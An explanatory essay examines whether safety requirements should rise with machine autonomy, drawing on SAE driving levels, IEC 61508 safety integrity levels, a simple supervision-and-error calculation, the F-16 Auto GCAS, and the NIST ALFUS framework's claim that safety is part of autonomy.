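# Why higher autonomy should be paired with higher safety requirements

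## What autonomy levels and safety levels measure

The pairing principle is the claim that safety requirements should rise with a machine's autonomy level. An autonomy level ranks how much of a task a machine does without human action or supervision. A car that holds its speed while the driver steers ranks low, and a driverless taxi ranks near the top. The principle matters to people who build or regulate cars, drones, ships, weapons and software agents. The integral claim is a related view that the ability to stay safe without human help is part of autonomy itself.

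Testing either claim requires one scale for autonomy and another for safety. Different committees wrote these scales for different purposes. They are easy to confuse because both use small whole numbers, but level 4 on the best-known driving scale is unrelated to level 4 on the best-known safety scale.

### Hazard and risk

*Advancing safety in transport through automation* (2021), a report by Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, defines a hazard as any source of potential harm. The spinning blade of a robotic lawnmower is a hazard in this sense. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is how often to expect it. Risk takes both into account, so a mower that scratches a hand every summer can have a risk comparable to one that cuts off a toe once in several thousand summers.

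Engineers often sort severity and likelihood into coarse bins before they calculate anything. The IET gives a common scheme with four bins for severity, from "negligible" (minor injuries at worst) to "catastrophic" (several deaths), and six for likelihood, from "frequent" to "incredible". A lost toe would probably fall into the second-lowest severity bin, "marginal", because nobody dies. The risk of death can be measured more finely in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of dying. By the IET's figures, a person incurs one micromort by travelling about 230 miles by car or six miles by motorbike.

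CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable levels of risk. Under that definition, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can call a machine safe.

### The six driving levels

Some autonomy scales have several dimensions. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has three axes, one of which is independence from humans. The scale for cars is simpler. SAE International, a standards body for automotive and aerospace engineers, defines it in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. The levels are based on who does which part of the moment-to-moment work of driving. One part is the fallback, the response when the automated system fails or leaves the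 conditions it was designed for.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who handles failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
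| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A person on standby | Limited conditions |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is a Level 1 feature, and a driverless campus shuttle is Level 4. The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can run at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 4 while it parks itself. In the lower half of the table, anyone who is supposed to be paying attention is still driving, according to a rule of thumb in *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay guide to the standard.

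The "limited conditions" in the last column are the operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds, areas and times of day in which a system's makers designed it to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle for a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. When a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, the driver or the system may bring it to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains the term as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped, and finds it ambiguous. Stopping on the hard shoulder or in the lane of travel can count, so the term alone does not specify how much risk remains.

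The table describes how work is divided between human and machine, and SAE's committee takes care to prevent readers from treating it as a grade of safety. The levels follow the roles that the design gives to human and machine, whatever either of them actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who neglects the road with adaptive cruise control on but still has the role of driver. Someone asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is likewise still classified as the person on standby. Manufacturers assign the level themselves from their design intent, and the committee says that no complete set of tests could verify it. The committee also says that failing to meet the definition of Level 4 does not make a feature unsafe, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2.

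A vehicle's autonomy level can be a poor guide to how hard it is to make the vehicle safe. Automatic emergency braking exists purely to prevent or soften crashes, yet a car with no other automation stays at Level 0 because the system acts only for a moment and the driver's job does not change. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. Barriers keep everything else off the track, which makes the driving easy to automate. SAE's committee points out that a Level 3 feature on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, must meet a significantly higher technical bar than these shuttles.

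This is a problem for the pairing principle, which needs ordered levels. The committee calls its levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are names and not ranks, but it also describes a step-wise progression through them. The table supports that description, since no step up gives the human more to do, and every step removes a duty or a limit on where the system works. The levels are therefore ordered by human involvement, but the principle cannot treat a higher level as proof of a more dangerous machine. J3016 gives the integral claim slightly more support, because the main difference between Level 3 and Level 4 is that a Level 4 system can perform the fallback itself. The definition includes no figure for how reliably the system must do it.

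### Safety integrity levels

Most machines that could hurt people have functions that exist only to prevent injury. A mower, for example, might have a switch that stops the blade when someone lifts the body off the grass. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), an International Electrotechnical Commission standard known as IEC 61508, grades such functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. The grade is called a safety integrity level, or SIL. A lift switch that sticks in the "on the ground" position has failed dangerously, because the blade will keep turning when it should stop. Stopping the blade for no reason is a nuisance but doesn't count as a dangerous failure.

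The standard has four safety levels and limits failures in two ways. For a function that works continuously, or that the machine needs more than once a year, the limit is a rate of failures per hour. For a function needed once a year or less, the limit is the chance of failure each time it is needed. Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor manufacturer, reproduces the second set of limits in its product documentation.

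| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Chance of failure per use (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Each safety integrity level (SIL) is ten times stricter than the one before it. A function that runs continuously fails dangerously about once in 11 years at the loosest limit of SIL 1 and about once in 114,000 years at the strictest limit of SIL 4.

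The limit applies to the whole chain of parts behind the function. *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, a note from the industrial controls maker Schneider Electric, tells engineers to add up the parts' hourly failure rates and compare the total with the limit. Suppose the function that keeps the mower inside its boundary needs a sensor, a controller and a motor drive, and each fails dangerously 6 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. Each part alone would meet SIL 2, but the total is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which only meets SIL 1.

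A SIL applies to a single function rather than a whole machine, and it addresses the risk that the function will fail, not whether the function was a good choice. A lift switch rated SIL 4 would not protect a child who slides a hand under the mower without lifting it. The IET warns that the definitions and values for a given SIL vary between applications, so comparing a railway's SIL 3 with a factory's requires some care. Carmakers use their own adaptation, ISO 26262.

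### Three meanings of "higher safety requirements"

People who call for higher safety requirements can mean a stricter risk target, a stricter integrity requirement or a stricter assurance requirement.

A risk target is the acceptable rate of harm, such as deaths per hour of operation or per mile. One method in the European railway standard EN 50126 starts from the natural death rate of young people aged five to 15, which in Germany is about 2 in 10,000 per year. A new technical system may add at most one twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people per year. A target can also be relative. Under a rule known by its French acronym, GAMAB, a new guided transport system must be at least as safe as any equivalent existing system. British practice often sets no number. Whoever is responsible for a risk must reduce it unless they can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the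 benefit.

An integrity requirement, such as SIL 2 for the mower's lift switch, limits how often a machine's own function may fail dangerously. Engineers can derive it from the risk target. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a support page from another controls manufacturer, describes the method for rarely used functions. The engineer divides how often the harmful event may happen (*h*) by how often the machine calls on the function (*d*), which gives roughly the permitted chance of failure per use.

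An assurance requirement is a demand for analysis, testing, evidence or approval before use. Such requirements exist because confirming the SIL 4 figure through operation alone would mean running a machine for 114,000 years, which is impossible. A common form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an automated car, the stated use is the operational design domain. In its guidance, the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle drives safely inside that domain, detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by handing control back to a human driver or reaching a minimal risk condition. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* points out that a narrower domain makes for a smaller safety case, but only if the vehicle has some way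 of staying inside it.

These requirements often rise together. A stricter risk target tends to raise the SIL, and IEC 61508 prescribes more rigorous development methods at higher SILs. They can also change independently, as the mower shows. Suppose someone lifts a running mower once in ten years, and the maker accepts one exposure to a moving blade in 500 years. The switch may then fail on at most 1 lift in 50, which is SIL 1.

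Now a regulator makes the risk target ten times stricter, at one exposure in 5,000 years. The maker fits a locking cover, so people lift a running mower only once in a hundred years. The switch may still fail 1 time in 50, so its integrity requirement has not changed. If the target instead stays at one exposure in 500 years but the mower moves to a public park, where somebody lifts it once a year, the switch may fail only 1 time in 500. The integrity requirement is then SIL 2, although the accepted level of harm is the same.

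Assurance can also rise alone. The draft third edition of IEC 61508's general requirements adds more detailed rules on the competence of the people involved and new rules on how independent the assurance work must be, but neither addition limits failure rates. The 61508 Association, which contributes to the revision, gives early 2027 as the edition's expected date on its *Standards Development* page. For the mower, the equivalent would be a rule that an outside laboratory must test the lift switch against the same 1-in-50 figure. The switch would be as reliable as before, but buyers would have better reason to believe the figure.

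## The argument that safety requirements should rise with autonomy

A person who watches a machine and can stop it acts as a safety barrier. Suppose the owner of a robotic lawnmower sits on the porch with a stop button. When the mower makes a dangerous error, such as failing to detect a child on the grass, the owner usually stops it in time. Once the owner goes indoors, nobody is there to stop it, so the mower has to make fewer dangerous errors to keep injuries as rare as before.

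The core argument for pairing higher autonomy with higher safety requirements has three premises: human supervisors catch some dangerous errors, greater autonomy removes those supervisors, and the accepted rate of harm stays the same. If all three hold, the limit on the machine's own errors must be stricter. We can calculate how much stricter with simple algebra.

### Deriving the limit

Let λ be the rate at which the machine makes dangerous errors and p the share of them that the human catches. Harm then occurs at a rate of λ(1 − p). If the risk target is H, then λ(1 − p) can be at most H, which means that

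λ ≤ H / (1 − p)

This example assumes, purely for illustration, an H of 5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, or about one injury in 2,300 years of continuous running. It also treats the mower as a single function that runs continuously, so that the hourly SIL limits apply.

| Share of errors the owner catches (p) | Permitted dangerous errors per hour (λ) | Roughly one error in | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 years | SIL 1 |
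| 0.9 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 230 years | SIL 2 |
| 0 (nobody is watching) | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,300 years | SIL 3 |

H is the same in every row, so the machine has to improve more when it loses an owner who caught more of its errors. Losing an owner who catches 90% of errors makes the limit ten times stricter, and losing one who catches 99% makes it a hundred times stricter.

If a supervisor catches 90% of a system's errors instead of 99%, ten times as many go uncaught, so the limit on the system's error rate must be ten times stricter. This complicates the principle that safety requirements should rise with autonomy, because a driver who falls asleep catches no errors even though the car's autonomy level hasn't changed. Real supervisors may also catch fewer errors than designers assume, as the 2018 crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, suggests.

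Car engineers have a longer version of the same calculation. It comes from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes an example in the standard that splits the accepted rate of harm into four factors:

accepted rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × chance of a hazardous situation × chance that nobody controls it × chance of severe harm

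For a car that brakes for no reason, the second factor might be the chance that another car is close behind, and the third might be the chance that the driver behind fails to stop. Engineers fill in the last three factors and solve for the first. If the second and fourth are both 1, the result is the mower's formula, with 1 − p as the chance that nobody controls the situation.

The extra factors could let a maker remove the supervisor without making the machine itself more reliable. If the owner goes indoors but puts up a fence, so that only 1 in 100 of the mower's dangerous errors happens with a child nearby, the limit goes back to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1. The argument therefore holds only if the surroundings stay the same.

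Removing the supervisor doesn't always reduce p to zero either. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on hazard analysis for automated driving, notes that driver assistance relies on the driver to intervene, while a driverless car may have nobody on board and other road users can often do little to prevent harm. Even then, a pedestrian might avoid being hit by jumping out of the way.

The first premise also leaves out the harm that supervisors cause. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, warn that coordination between a machine and its operator can introduce failures of its own. If mistaken interventions and botched handovers cause harm at a rate e, the limit becomes

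λ ≤ (H − e) / (1 − p)

With p at 0.9 and e at 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, the machine may make 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous errors per hour, the same as with no supervisor. In general, the supervisor stops being useful when e reaches p × H. If e is higher than that, the machine would be allowed more dangerous errors without the supervisor.

### Unpredictable conditions, shared faults and reaction time

Supporters of the pairing principle can add other reasons for it, although each applies to some autonomous machines more than others.

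One reason to raise safety requirements with autonomy is that machines with more autonomy often work in wider and less predictable conditions. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that certification tends to assume that the possible hazards are finite, that engineers can identify them all in advance, and that they will not change during the machine's life. These assumptions are doubtful for a care robot in a family home. Its makers can't be sure of its surroundings, and if it also learns as it works, they can't be sure of its behaviour either.

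A human supervisor can handle some hazards that nobody wrote down. A pilot would notice if a wing came off, so no rule tells pilots to keep checking that both wings are attached. Fisher and colleagues point out that engineers would have to design an automated pilot to recognise this fault. Otherwise it might respond only to the resulting instability and choose manoeuvres that need both wings.

But some autonomous systems work in predictable conditions. Airport shuttles run on enclosed tracks, and Fisher and colleagues describe driverless underground trains in Nuremberg that had run for over a decade without an accident by the time of their paper. Open conditions mainly affect assurance, because nobody can show that λ is below the limit if the analysis leaves out some of the hazards.

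Another reason is that a whole fleet can share one software fault. Unlike human drivers, who have different weaknesses, ten thousand cars with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day. Topcu and colleagues note that autonomous systems also inherit vulnerabilities from open-source software and a deep supply chain, so a fault could affect machines from more than one maker.

A fault shared by a whole fleet can cause many accidents at once without raising the average rate of harm. Suppose a fault causes one accident per car every ten years. If the accidents are independent, a fleet of 10,000 cars has about 1,000 a year. If they all happen at once, the fleet has 10,000 in one day and none for the rest of the decade, which is the same average. To justify stricter requirements on this ground, a regulator would have to consider 10,000 accidents in one day worse than the same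 number spread over a decade, perhaps because hospitals could not cope. Ordinary cars have the same problem with their brake software, although their drivers may notice and respond in different ways. Shared software also has an advantage, since one update can correct the whole fleet.

Third, automated trading systems buy and sell too quickly for anyone to check each order, and Fisher and colleagues expect humans to keep only high-level oversight of them. Each system operates largely among rivals whose strategies are secret, so nobody can reliably predict runaway feedback between them. US authorities tightened the rules after the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices. The rules cover, among other things, a firm's responsibility to supervise its trading systems adequately.

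Even a small share of errors too fast to catch can make a supervisor much less useful. Suppose the mower's owner catches 99% of the errors that develop slowly and none of those that take less than a second. If 5% of all errors are fast, the owner catches about 94% overall. The limit on λ then falls from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which moves the mower from SIL 1 to SIL 2 even though the owner is still supervising. Speed is therefore a reason for strict requirements at any autonomy level, while a slow machine with no supervisor may give bystanders plenty of time to get out of the way.

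### How Fisher and colleagues relate autonomy, harm and regulation

Fisher and colleagues call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without outside supervision or control. They distinguish the level of autonomy, which roughly follows the SAE scale, from its scope, which is how much the system can do by itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans its work around the household's schedule has a wider scope than one that only avoids the furniture. Widening the scope can lower the level of autonomy, because a machine with more to do may need help with some of it.

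They rate seven kinds of system on both measures, and also on potential harm and on how much regulation already exists.

| System | Scope of autonomy | Level aimed for | Potential harm | Existing regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Low | High | None | Low |
| Automated trading system | Low to medium | High | High | Low to medium |
| Driverless train | Low to medium | Full | Very high | High |
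| Unmanned aircraft | Medium | Full | Very high | Medium |
| Self-driving car | Medium to high | Full | High | Low to medium |
| Personal assistant software | High | Full | Low to medium | Low |
| Home assistant robot | High | High | Medium | Low |

These are rough judgments from 2020, and "harm" includes financial and social damage as well as injury. All seven systems aim for a high or full level of autonomy, yet their potential harm ranges from none to very high. The scope of a system's autonomy doesn't predict danger any better than the level does, since the trains have a narrower scope than the home robots but could do far more harm.

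Fisher and colleagues expect systems that could do more harm to need stronger regulation, and autonomous systems to need further rules, especially where autonomy affects safety. This fits the algebra fairly well, since the severity of a possible accident helps determine H, and removing the human changes p.

Existing rules mostly cover the first part. Rail has the strongest regulation of the seven, but Fisher and colleagues consider it unprepared for higher levels of autonomy. At present, trackside equipment or a control centre gives each train permission to enter a section of track. Researchers are studying whether trains could take over that decision, but it is unclear how anyone would approve such a system.

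Where rules are missing, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with the licence that a human needs for the same job. Regulators would work out which abilities the licence tests and how to test software for them. A written exam, for example, would be a poor choice because software could memorise the answers without being able to apply them. Regulators would then list the abilities that examiners take for granted in people, such as common sense and a wish to stay alive, and check for those too.

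This proposal is for stricter assurance and gives no figure for λ or H. The two kinds of requirement are linked, however. Fisher and colleagues note that IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous ways of specifying and checking software, at every SIL except the lowest. That recommendation would apply to a mower that moves from SIL 1 to SIL 2 because its owner is less attentive.

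### Autonomy without much hazard

A robot vacuum cleaner is a counterexample to any rule that sets safety requirements by autonomy level alone. Because it works unsupervised for hours, such a rule would require more safety engineering for it than for a car with a human driver. Yet Fisher and colleagues rate its potential harm as "none" and find that only general laws, such as those on electrical equipment and batteries, apply to it. They add that people often think formal checks of its software are not worth the effort.

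The argument that safety requirements should rise with autonomy compares the same machine with and without a supervisor. In the four-factor formula, a vacuum cleaner's chance of causing severe harm is close to zero, so its permitted rate of hazardous behaviour is very high. Removing a supervisor who catches 90% of errors cuts that rate to a tenth, but the machine will never reach even the lower rate. The pairing principle therefore describes how the requirement for a given hazard changes when the human supervisor is removed, and it cannot be used to rank different machines.

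The rating of "none" also depends on the setting. Fisher and colleagues assume that people in the house know about the robot and can avoid it. They include robots that cut grass in the same example, which seems too lenient because a mower has a blade. A robot mower could have the same autonomy level and even the same navigation software as a robot vacuum cleaner and still need stricter limits.

### Automation as a safety measure

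A more serious objection is that automation is often meant to make people safer. Automatic emergency braking stops a car when the driver fails to. If stricter requirements delay such a system, drivers go without its protection.

A more dramatic example is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine, describes how it works. The system predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

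Pilots need this help because hard turns drain blood from the brain and can knock them out. In one case that Shapiro describes, a student passed out and his jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from death when the system recovered the aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that two other pilots lost consciousness over a range in Nevada, woke during the automatic pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

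Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says in *Auto GCAS* that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company's chief executive in Israel said it had saved at least that many when she announced plans to fit it to Israel's F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, gives a slightly lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. These sources all have an interest in the system's success, but the benefit is plausible because AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to collisions with the ground.

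An automated system can catch a pilot's dangerous errors. If pilots would crash at a rate c without the system, and it prevents a share q of those crashes, installing it saves lives as long as it causes crashes at a rate below qc. Greater autonomy can therefore reduce total harm. This is consistent with the pairing principle, which concerns how reliable the system must be once it has control.

On that narrower point, Auto GCAS supports the principle. Unlike a warning light, it has access to the controls and can put a jet into a violent climb. Its designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro lists as do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. The first forbids it from endangering the aircraft or pilot, and the second forbids it from acting unless a crash would otherwise happen. Preventing collisions ranks last, even though it is the system's purpose.

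The order makes sense because the two kinds of failure have different consequences. If Auto GCAS misses an imminent crash, an unconscious pilot is no worse off than in a jet without it, but if it pulls up for no reason, it endangers a pilot who was flying safely. Lockheed Martin says that the pilot can override the system, but that helps only a pilot who is awake and has time to do so. Likewise, if automatic emergency braking fails to activate, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, but if it brakes hard when the road ahead is clear, it can cause a rear-end crash.

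The two failures, missing a needed pull-up and making an unnecessary one, also need separate evidence. Shapiro reports that AFRL's tests, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those tests were independent and typical of real use, they show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 attempts, which is within SIL 2 for a rarely used function. They don't show how often the system pulls up unnecessarily, which engineers would have to measure over hours of ordinary flying.

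The objection still has merit when it comes to delay. According to Shapiro, Auto GCAS was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the programme was halted over data about the causes of crashes. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, began a review and found that the data lacked flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. The system entered service about a decade later.

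Poor accident analysis caused that delay, but an excessive safety requirement could have the same effect. Topcu and colleagues argue that demanding too much assurance may stifle innovation and leave society exposed to future shocks, while demanding too little puts the public at risk today.

### Stricter integrity or a lower risk target

A critic can also accept the algebra but object that it proves less than people want. H stays the same throughout the mower example, so the argument supports a stricter integrity requirement (a lower λ) but gives no reason to tolerate fewer injuries from a machine just because it is autonomous.

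This is correct, as the order of work under ISO 21448 shows. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that engineers first choose a benchmark, such as accident statistics or the criteria for a comparable system already in use. They then derive the acceptable level of risk from it and decide how much testing would show that the system meets that level. In the mower's terms, they settle H before asking what p is. Someone who wants a lower H needs a separate reason, perhaps that people resent risks they cannot influence. Requiring a driverless car to be safer than a human driver would need such a reason.

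The assurance requirement does rise, because rarer errors take longer to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that λ is below a limit L, a maker needs about 3/L hours of running without a dangerous error. For the mower with an attentive owner, that is 600,000 hours, which a test fleet of 1,000 mowers could complete in 25 days of continuous running. With nobody watching, it is 60 million hours, which would take the same fleet almost seven years. A single dangerous error in that time would mean more testing, and a major software update could make much of the earlier evidence irrelevant.

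## An early framework for unmanned systems and the claim that safety is part of autonomy

In the mower calculation, autonomy means the absence of a supervisor. Autonomy can also mean an ability, and in that sense a mower that runs over feet might count as less autonomous than one that avoids them. The claim that safety is integral to autonomy relies on this second meaning.

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) defines autonomy as an unmanned system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act "to achieve its goals as assigned". An unmanned system is a powered machine that acts on the physical world with no operator on board. The term includes unattended munitions but not missiles or artillery.

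The framework came out of 17 workshops that NIST sponsored from 2003 for government laboratories, the armed forces and their contractors. Many of its examples are military because the group worked closely with the US Army's Future Combat System programme, though it also discussed a hypothetical autonomous lawnmower. A 2007 US defence safety guide drew on the framework's terms.

### Why a washing machine does not score high

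Huang and colleagues say that people conventionally judge autonomy by how little human help a machine needs. A washing machine needs none during a wash, so it would rank near the top by that measure. To avoid that result, they describe a machine's capability on three axes.

Mission complexity is the difficulty of the job, which includes how many subtasks it has, how precise the machine must be and whether it must work with others. Environmental complexity includes terrain, weather, moving obstacles and radio interference. Human independence is how much of the planning and decision-making the machine does itself, and how much of an operator's time it needs. A washing machine rates high only on human independence, because it repeats one simple job inside a closed drum.

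The group had not settled on how to measure most of this. One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would serve its goal. In the middle of a large flat field, every direction works and the ratio is 1. If only two out of ten moves work, the ratio is 5, and if none work, it is infinite. The ratio does not reflect how hard each move is, so the group suggests grading difficulty separately, for example by how much clearance a narrow bridge leaves.

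Huang and colleagues use "autonomy level" for human independence alone and treat the other axes as its context. People often asked the group whether an ant has the same autonomy level as a fully autonomous machine. The two might get the same number, but in totally different contexts. The pairing principle uses this narrow sense of level, while the claim that safety is part of autonomy is about what a machine can do on all three axes.

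### Risk as a gap in capability

In a short passage on safety, Huang and colleagues postulate that a mission's risk grows as the machine's capability falls further short of what the mission requires, on any of the axes. If the machine meets or exceeds every requirement, they expect the risk to be lower, though not zero.

Suppose a town council buys a robotic mower designed for fenced gardens and sends it to a public park. An appendix to the framework scores each axis from 0 to 3 at every level of capability except the highest. The scores below use that scale but are invented.

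| | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the park requires | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Garden mower | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Premium garden mower | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The garden mower can plan its route and run for most of the day without help, but it can't cope with dogs, picnics or children who run towards it. Its total is two points below the park's, so the council can see that something is missing but not what. The premium mower plans its own week and works all season without help. Its total matches the park's, but it is no better at avoiding children than the garden mower.

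The total hides the problem because a surplus on one axis cancels a shortfall on another. A better method is to work out the shortfall on each axis and count any surplus as zero:

shortfall on an axis = max(0, capability required − capability available)

Both mowers then have a shortfall of 2 for the environment and 0 elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues give no such formula, but they also doubt totals. They point out that scores of (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) all total 15, and they leave open whether that number means anything. The group generally thought that a single index oversimplifies autonomy. Even within an axis, they sometimes prefer the lowest score to the average because, for example, a machine with poor perception can't carry out complex tactics however well it plans them.

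Industrial robots had a similar gap. In a talk at NIST's *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems Workshop* (2007), Vladimir Lumelsky of NASA noted that the manuals for most robot arms forbid people from entering a running robot's workspace. The arms are strong enough to hurt someone, and their sensing is too poor to be trusted around people. He thought the problem was the robot's interaction with its environment, not the job it was built for. Keeping people out closes the gap by simplifying the environment, as the fence did for the mower.

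If the postulate is right, a more capable machine is safer at a given job, provided the extra capability is on an axis where it fell short. This supports the claim that safety is integral to autonomy more directly than it supports the pairing principle. The postulate can also accommodate the pairing principle, since a mission requires more independence once the supervisor leaves. But it then calls for more capability, not for a stricter risk target, integrity requirement or assurance requirement. Huang and colleagues suggest that buyers could use the levels as minimum requirements in a specification, but a mower could meet a minimum score for the environment and still fail too often.

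Huang and colleagues offer no accident data or experiments to support the postulate, and they say the area needs further investigation. Huang presented a separate paper on safety at the same workshop as Lumelsky. According to the abstract on NIST's website, it attempts to lay out how safety and risk "might be established from the Framework", which suggests the idea was still tentative.

The postulate is also doubtful as it stands because it leaves out the severity of failures. A robot vacuum cleaner and a mower with the same shortfall would count as equally risky. The shortfall is therefore a better guide to how likely a machine is to fail than to how much harm the failure would do.

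The scores also can't support precise comparisons. Huang and colleagues say that risk may be proportional to the gap, but concede that the steps between autonomy levels may be unequal and partly subjective. A gap of 2 may therefore be much more or much less than twice as risky as a gap of 1.

Finally, people may give a better machine harder work. A council with a mower rated 3 for its environment might send it to a playground at lunchtime, and the gap would reopen.

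### Eight layers of protection

Huang and colleagues also borrow a safety model from manufacturing process plants. It has eight layers, each of which takes over when the ones before it fail:

1. Inherently safe equipment and plant design
2. Process control with safety functions
3. Alarms and intervention by operators
4. Safety shutdown and interlocks
5. Response to fire and gas
6. Containment of the hazard
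7. Evacuation of the plant
8. Evacuation of the surrounding community

Each layer should be designed independently of the others, although they have to work together. If the layers fail independently, their chances of failure multiply. Suppose control, operators and shutdown each miss 1 in 10 of the dangerous events that reach them. Then 1 event in 1,000 gets past all three. Without the operators, 1 in 100 does, the same tenfold increase as for a mower whose owner used to catch 90% of its errors.

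The multiplication is not valid if layers share a weakness. If the alarm and the automatic shutdown rely on the same sensor, a failure of that sensor disables both. A designer who replaces operators with another automatic system therefore has to check whether the new system shares a weakness with the existing ones.

The model also shows that a machine doesn't have to provide its own safety. A containment wall protects the neighbours however capable the equipment behind it is. Huang and colleagues note that safety tasks in the later layers are more complex and involve more people and equipment. They think more capable machines may help there, but add that designers must carefully consider how humans and machines interact.

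### Testing the integral claim

Under the ALFUS definition, safety is part of autonomy only if the goals assigned to the system include it. If a robotic mower's goal is to cut the grass without hurting anyone, and it can't avoid a child, then it can't achieve its goal and so falls short of autonomy. If the goal is only to cut the grass, the same mower can injure a child, finish the lawn and still count as fully autonomous.

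Huang and colleagues say that mission goals should address safety margins, and their description of the highest capability includes minimising risk. But their advice to write safety into the goals implies that people could leave it out. It also gives safety no special status among the goals. A mower that can only leave wavy stripes when its owner asks for straight ones falls short of autonomy for the same reason as a mower that cannot meet a safety goal.

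A better argument that safety is integral to autonomy relies on human independence. If a mower can't avoid children, a responsible owner has to watch it, and a machine that needs watching is not independent. Huang and colleagues describe this axis as the independence "that can be allowed", which seems to call for a judgment about whether it is safe to leave the machine alone. This argument holds for any assigned goals, as long as people refuse to leave a dangerous machine unattended.

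The proposed measurements fit this argument less well. One is the share of mission time that an operator spends interacting with the machine, and Huang and colleagues suggest that monitoring could count towards it. This measurement reflects how people use the machine, so a mower whose owner watches from the porch for the whole hour would be near the bottom of the axis. If the owner goes indoors, the mower moves to the top, although it is no better at avoiding children.

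Weapons limit the claim further. An unattended munition's goals may include killing people, so autonomy can't always require a machine to harm nobody. At most, it requires the machine to harm only people its goals permit it to harm.

Anyone who accepts both that safety is part of autonomy and that higher autonomy calls for stricter safety requirements must use "autonomy" in a different sense in each claim. Otherwise, a regulator might rank mowers by their capability, including their ability to stay safe, and set stricter requirements for higher ranks. A mower that can't detect children would then face looser requirements even if its owner left it running alone in a park, where the second claim is meant to make them stricter.

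The regulator can avoid this by applying the pairing principle to the autonomy people grant a machine and the integral claim to the autonomy it can handle, which makes the two claims compatible. On this reading, the risk postulate amounts to a warning against granting a machine more autonomy than it can handle.

### Enforcing one's own limits

The person who assigns a system's goals is often not the one who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose definitions that would help. Under these definitions, a system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. If a mower's owner left children out of its goals, the neighbours' constraints would still apply.

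Koopman and Widen observe that a human operator is often responsible for keeping a system within the environment that its safety case covers. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid extreme weather. They remove the environment from the definition of a safety case, so the safety case must also cover what happens at the environment's edges. A driverless car might have to refuse a trip outside its operational design domain, and it would need a reasonably safe response to a sudden downpour when the forecast was sunny.

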